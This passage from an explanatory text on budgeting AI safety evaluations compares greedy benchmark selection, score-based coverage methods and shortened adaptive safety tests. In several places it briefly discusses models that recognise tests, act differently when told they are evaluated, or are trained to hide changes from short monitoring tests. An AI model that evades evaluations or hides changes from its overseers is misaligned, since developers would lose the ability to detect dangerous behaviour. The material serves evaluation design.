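A greedy algorithm avoids the search by starting with an empty suite and repeatedly adding whichever test raises F the most, until the money runs out. After each addition, it recalculates what each remaining test would add, because tests overlap, as E1 and E2 do.

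The table shows what each test in the invented suite would add if it were chosen first. The last column gives each cell's expected harm multiplied by the test's detection probability.

| Test | Cells | Expected harm in those cells | Harm it would detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 3 | 15 | 7.1 |
| E2 | 2 | 5 | 3.1 |
| E3 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| E4 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| E5 | 1 | 50 | 15 |

If the developer can afford two tests and counts covered cells, the algorithm picks E1 first, and E3, E4 and E5 then tie with one new cell each. If the developer chooses E3, perhaps because it is the cheapest, the two tests cover four of the six cells but only 15% of the expected harm. If the developer counts expected harm instead, the algorithm picks E4 and E5, which cover 85% of it.

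Choosing tests by how much harm they would detect gives a third answer, E5 followed by E1. Together they would detect 22.1 units, compared with 20 for E4 and E5. E4 is a poor test, but without it the suite doesn't cover bioweapons. The algorithm can only choose among existing tests, so the developer should probably build a better bioweapons test.

### What the 63% guarantee requires

Greedy selection can miss the best suite. Suppose there are six equally important cells and only two tests can be run. Test X covers three cells, Y covers the other three, and Z covers two of X's cells and two of Y's. Greedy selection takes Z first because it covers the most cells, then adds X or Y for a total of five, while X and Y together would have covered all six.

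Smola (2026) explains in *Submodular Benchmark Selection* that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for the same number of tests if three conditions hold. An empty suite must score zero, adding a test must never lower the score, and a test must never add more to a suite than it would have added to a smaller part of that suite. Mathematicians call a score with this last property, diminishing returns, submodular.

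The 63% comes from a short argument. Suppose the best suite of k tests scores OPT. At any stage, adding all k of those tests to the current suite would close the whole gap to OPT. Because returns diminish, at least one of them would close 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy pick does at least as well. After k picks, the remaining gap is at most

(1 − 1/k)ᵏ × OPT

which is 25% of OPT for two picks and approaches 1/e, or 37%, as k grows. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more in general, though Smola found that greedy selection came much closer to the best score on real data.

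Weighted coverage meets all three conditions. But the guarantee applies only to the score, so its usefulness depends on how accurate the weights and the marks in the matrix are. The guarantee also compares the suite with the best one the developer could assemble from the available tests, and even that suite may be bad.

Comparing tests by their gain per day or per dollar is a natural way to account for differences in time and cost, but it can produce a much worse suite. Suppose ten days remain, and the only candidates left are E3, which takes a quarter of a day, and E4, which takes all ten. E3 adds 8 units of expected harm per day and E4 adds 5, so the algorithm picks E3, which leaves too little time for E4. The suite gains 2 units instead of 50. The usual fix is to compare the finished suite with the best single test that fits the budget, and keep whichever scores higher. The guarantee for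 this version is half as strong, about 32%.

Some sensible goals for a safety suite also violate the condition of diminishing returns. For example, a minimum standard might require a detection probability of 0.5 for undermining oversight. Two independent tests that each detect 30% of problems would reach 51% together, but neither meets the standard alone. An algorithm that gives credit only for meeting the standard would give no credit for the first test added, so it might never add either. Tests can also complement each other in other ways. Measuring how easily the model recognises E5 as a test doesn't detect dangerous behaviour, but it helps the developer judge how far to trust E5.

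### Choosing tests from past scores

Weighted coverage needs a list of risks, a set of weights and somebody to mark the cells. Researchers who work on capability benchmarks usually do without these and choose tests using the scores of earlier models. They want to run a new model on a few benchmarks and predict its scores on the others. They often call this coverage too, meaning coverage of the other benchmarks rather than of risks.

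Smola recommends a method called facility location, after the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer is near one. The method scores a set of chosen benchmarks by taking every benchmark's correlation with its closest match in the set, counting negative correlations as zero, and adding these up. In the earlier example, E1 and E2 correlate at 0.9 and E3 correlates with neither. Choosing E1 first gives a score of 1.9, with 1 from E1 itself and 0.9 from E2. Adding E3 next would raise the score by 1, compared with only 0.1 for E2.

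On 11 tables of public scores, Smola compared facility location with two information measures borrowed from sensor placement and with three simple baselines. It was never significantly worse at predicting the missing scores, and it was significantly better than each alternative in about half to two-thirds of the comparisons.

Facility location tends to select a benchmark late if it correlates with no other, because adding it improves coverage of no other benchmark. That is sensible for predicting a leaderboard, but in a safety suite such a benchmark may be the only test for its risk.

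*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) applies greedy selection to the scores of 148 models, the higher-scoring half of a larger group, on 12 capability benchmarks. It measures coverage as roughly the share of the variation in all 12 sets of scores that the chosen benchmarks account for. Seven benchmarks reached 90% coverage. When Wang resampled the models 500 times, four benchmarks were among the seven at least 97% of the time, while the other three varied. Wang suggests keeping those four permanently and rotating the rest.

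The 90% figure overstates how well the seven benchmarks can replace the full suite. Wang compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Greedy selection helped when only two benchmarks were chosen, agreeing with the full ranking at 0.71, compared with 0.53 for a random pair. With seven, enough to reach 90%, it made no useful difference to the ranking, scoring 0.77 compared with an average of 0.79 for random choices.

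Wang also claims the 63% guarantee, which requires diminishing returns, and cites Das and Kempe (2011) for that property. But *Submodular meets Spectral*, the paper cited, shows that explained variance has diminishing returns only approximately. For example, a test of answer length may explain none of the variation in models' ability. Another test that measures an equal mix of ability and length would explain half of that variation, and the two tests together would explain all of it. The length test therefore improves the prediction of ability more as a second pick than as a first.

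Das and Kempe's guarantee is 1 − e^(−γ), where γ measures how closely the score follows diminishing returns. The guarantee is 63% when γ is 1 and 39% when γ is 0.5. A lower guarantee doesn't affect the finding about seven benchmarks, because Wang calculated their coverage directly.

In a separate experiment, Wang split the 12 benchmarks at random into two halves of six, 500 times. The two halves ranked different models first in 92% of the trials, which is a good reason not to put much weight on first place. On average, 2.83 of the top five models differed and about 2.17 were shared, far more than the 0.17 or so that two unrelated rankings of 148 models would share. The experiment doesn't separate noise from real differences in what the benchmarks measure.

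The experiment suggests that a claim such as "the safest model on the market" could easily depend on which half of a safety suite's tests the evaluators chose to run.

### Does Wang's bound on hidden differences work?

Wang also tries to calculate how different two models could be if they had the same scores on every benchmark. Wang represents a model's abilities as a shape inside a ball of radius R. Each benchmark measures the shape's width in one direction, leaving the directions in between unmeasured. Under Wang's formula, two shapes with the same measurements could differ by about 2Rω, where ω is the largest angle between any direction and the nearest benchmark.

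| Suite | Largest possible difference (2R) | Printed bound | Printed angle ω, in radians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 10.1 | 21.2 | 2.10 |
| The 12 benchmarks | 14.6 | 27.6 | 1.89 |
| LiveBench | 8.6 | 16.1 | 1.88 |

Two shapes inside the same ball of radius R can't differ by more than 2R, as Wang's appendix states. All three printed bounds are larger than that, so they rule nothing out. The angles are also impossible, because Wang's definition treats opposite directions as the same, so no angle can exceed a right angle (1.57 radians).

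Correcting the angles might not fix the bound. The formula gives more than 2R whenever ω is above 1, and Wang's reference value for 12 well-spread benchmarks is 1.20. Wang's claim that the hidden differences could be 26 to 385 times the gap between the top two models uses the same figures, so it is also unsupported. The experiment with random halves uses only the scores and doesn't depend on the bound.

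### Shorter versions of safety tests

A developer can also save money by shortening a test instead of dropping it. An adaptive test chooses each item according to the model's answers so far, as some computerised exams do for people. It uses item response theory to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from earlier models. The program starts with a rough estimate of the new model's ability, gives it the most informative item, updates the estimate and repeats. The information in an item is

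I = a² × P × (1 − P)

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the chance that the model passes. With a discrimination of 2, an item that the model has a 50% chance of passing scores 1, and an item that it has a 99% chance of passing scores 0.04.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this on its eight benchmarks, using models held out from calibration. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptive items estimated scores with 18–34% less error than ten random items. These short tests cost 97–99% less than the full benchmarks and ranked the models in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage of adaptive selection shrank as the tests grew longer, and at 50 items random selection estimated scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

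The researchers also built a fixed 25-item test for each of their three factors. The test for refusal strictness had clearly less error than a test of randomly chosen items (0.047 compared with 0.062), but the test for contextual harm was barely better than random (0.065 compared with 0.067).

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) did a similar study of six benchmarks. They looked for the shortest adaptive test whose ranking of ten held-out models correlated at 0.90 or more with the ranking from the full benchmark.

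| Benchmark | Items in full | Items in short test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

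Adaptive selection saved at least 80% wherever it reached the target, and 99.9% on AIR-Bench. It was no better than random selection on HarmBench and much worse on SafetyBench, where about 556 random items were enough. A developer should try a random sample first, because it needs no statistical model and may work as well.

The AIR-Bench result also shows that a test can rank models well while covering few risks. The benchmark divides its prompts among 314 categories of risk. If each prompt belongs to one category, a test of six prompts gives the developer no direct evidence about at least 308 of them. It can still put ten models in nearly the right order, because models that do badly in one category tend to do badly in others.

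### The items that every model passes

These methods keep the items that separate models, so researchers first remove any item that every model has passed. Spagliardi and colleagues discard items whose variance across models is 0.01 or less. They have at most 82 models per benchmark, and if one of 82 models has a different result from the rest, the variance is 0.012. Their rule therefore removes exactly the items on which all the models had the same result. An item that one model failed stays in, but the program will rarely choose it because most models are almost certain to pass.

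Removing an item that every earlier model passed loses nothing for a leaderboard, but in a release decision that item may guard against a catastrophic regression, where a new model fails at something all its predecessors did safely. SecureBio found such a regression on a biosecurity benchmark, where an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its classifiers was missing refusals. Trimming the suite based on earlier models' scores could have removed that benchmark as uninformative.

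A long record of passes is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 77 models have all passed an item, then by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as about 4%, or roughly one new model in 26. This estimate assumes the next model resembles the previous ones, but developers usually test a model because something about it is new.

A short test has the same weakness on the items it leaves out. Ten clean answers to random prompts are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, while 296 clean answers lower that limit to about 1%. An adaptive test can estimate the full score from ten items only on the assumption that the new model would answer the other 286 much as earlier models of similar ability did. That assumption fails for a model with a new, narrow flaw, such as helping with one kind of toxin.

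Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that reducing graded judgements to safe or unsafe, as they did, also discards information about how bad a failure is. An item that reveals mild rudeness in half of the models would then count as far more valuable than one that reveals help with a weapon in one model out of 80.

The savings also come mostly from tests that were already cheap. Both studies used prompts that a program can send and score automatically. The expensive parts of a safety suite are exercises with experts and long tests of agents. A developer can't use results from a few dozen earlier models to estimate how hard these tasks are if only three or four models have attempted them.

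*Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) offers a partial remedy by selecting prompts based on their content, not past scores, so that a small sample represents the whole collection. The study covers more than 61,000 prompts from 35 capability benchmarks. Such a method would not discard an item just because every model passed it. But it could still leave out a rare topic, such as pathogens, if only a handful of prompts in a large collection cover it.

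Short tests are most useful between releases, when the full suite is too expensive to run. A developer could run them on every new version during training and investigate any sudden change. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible on every item. Comparing each model's results on a 40-item test with its earlier results flagged 84% of these runs. A model trained to hide a change might be harder to catch. The researchers also warn that a short test shows only that fewer items can reproduce the benchmark, not that the benchmark predicts safe behaviour in real use.

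### Severe cells first

A developer can get much of the saving without most of the danger if it lets the risks decide what to test and uses past scores only to remove repetition:

1. Fix the list of cells and their weights, and mark the severe cells, before looking at any scores.
2. Set a minimum detection probability for each severe cell, and pay for tests until every severe cell reaches it.
3. Spend the rest of the budget with the greedy algorithm, counting the harm that each test would detect per unit of cost.
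4. Use past scores to trim near-duplicates within a cell, but never to choose between cells. In a severe cell, trim only if the remaining tests still meet the minimum.
5. Keep a sample of the items that every model has passed, and run the full versions before a major release.

Suppose the developer of the invented suite can afford four tests of equal cost and wants at least a 50% chance of detection in each of the two severe cells, bioweapon help and oversight problems. The patient attacker test described earlier has a 60% chance of detecting bioweapon help, so it is enough for that cell. E5 detects only 30% of oversight problems, so the developer adds a second, unrelated oversight test that is just as good, which raises the total to 51%. For the fourth test, the developer chooses E1, which would detect 7.1 more units of harm, compared with 3.1 for E2, 2 for E4 and 1.2 for E3.

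| | Original suite (E1 to E4) | Severe cells first |
|---|---|---|
| Cells covered | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Blind cell | Undermining oversight | Privacy leaks |
| Expected harm detected, of 117 units | 13.3 | 62.6 |

Both suites have four tests and 83% coverage, but the new suite would detect almost five times as much harm. The example makes the procedure look better than it is by giving every test the same cost. A test that uses a patient attacker with expert knowledge would cost far more than a set of written questions.

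The procedure has the main advantage of any minimum standard: success in ordinary cells can't make up for a gap in a severe one. It also uses score data to help determine whether two tests of the same risk repeat each other. But a high correlation should only prompt a check of how the two tests work, because tests that agree on past models can still disagree on a flawed one.

A serious objection is that severe cells could absorb the whole budget, especially if no existing test of undermining oversight is any good and the developer keeps buying weak ones. If the second oversight test shared E5's weaknesses and caught only 15% of what E5 misses, the two together would catch about 41%, still short of the minimum. The second test would add 5.3 units of detected harm, less than E1 would. At that point the developer should admit that it can't meet the standard, because another similar test would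 mostly create the appearance of effort.

Everyday harms could also get too little funding, but reserving a small budget for them would mostly solve this. The developer should also reserve some money for open-ended searches, because the algorithm doesn't count the discovery of risks that aren't on the list.

The procedure also keeps some tests that a purely statistical method would remove. If two tests are in different cells, the developer runs both, even if they have ranked every past model identically. Wang, whose method would flag such pairs, warns against treating the result about seven benchmarks as permission to test less, partly because redundant benchmarks protect against a model that has overfitted to one of them. The second test seems worth its cost for severe risks, but for ordinary ones a developer short of money could reasonably run it on only every third model.
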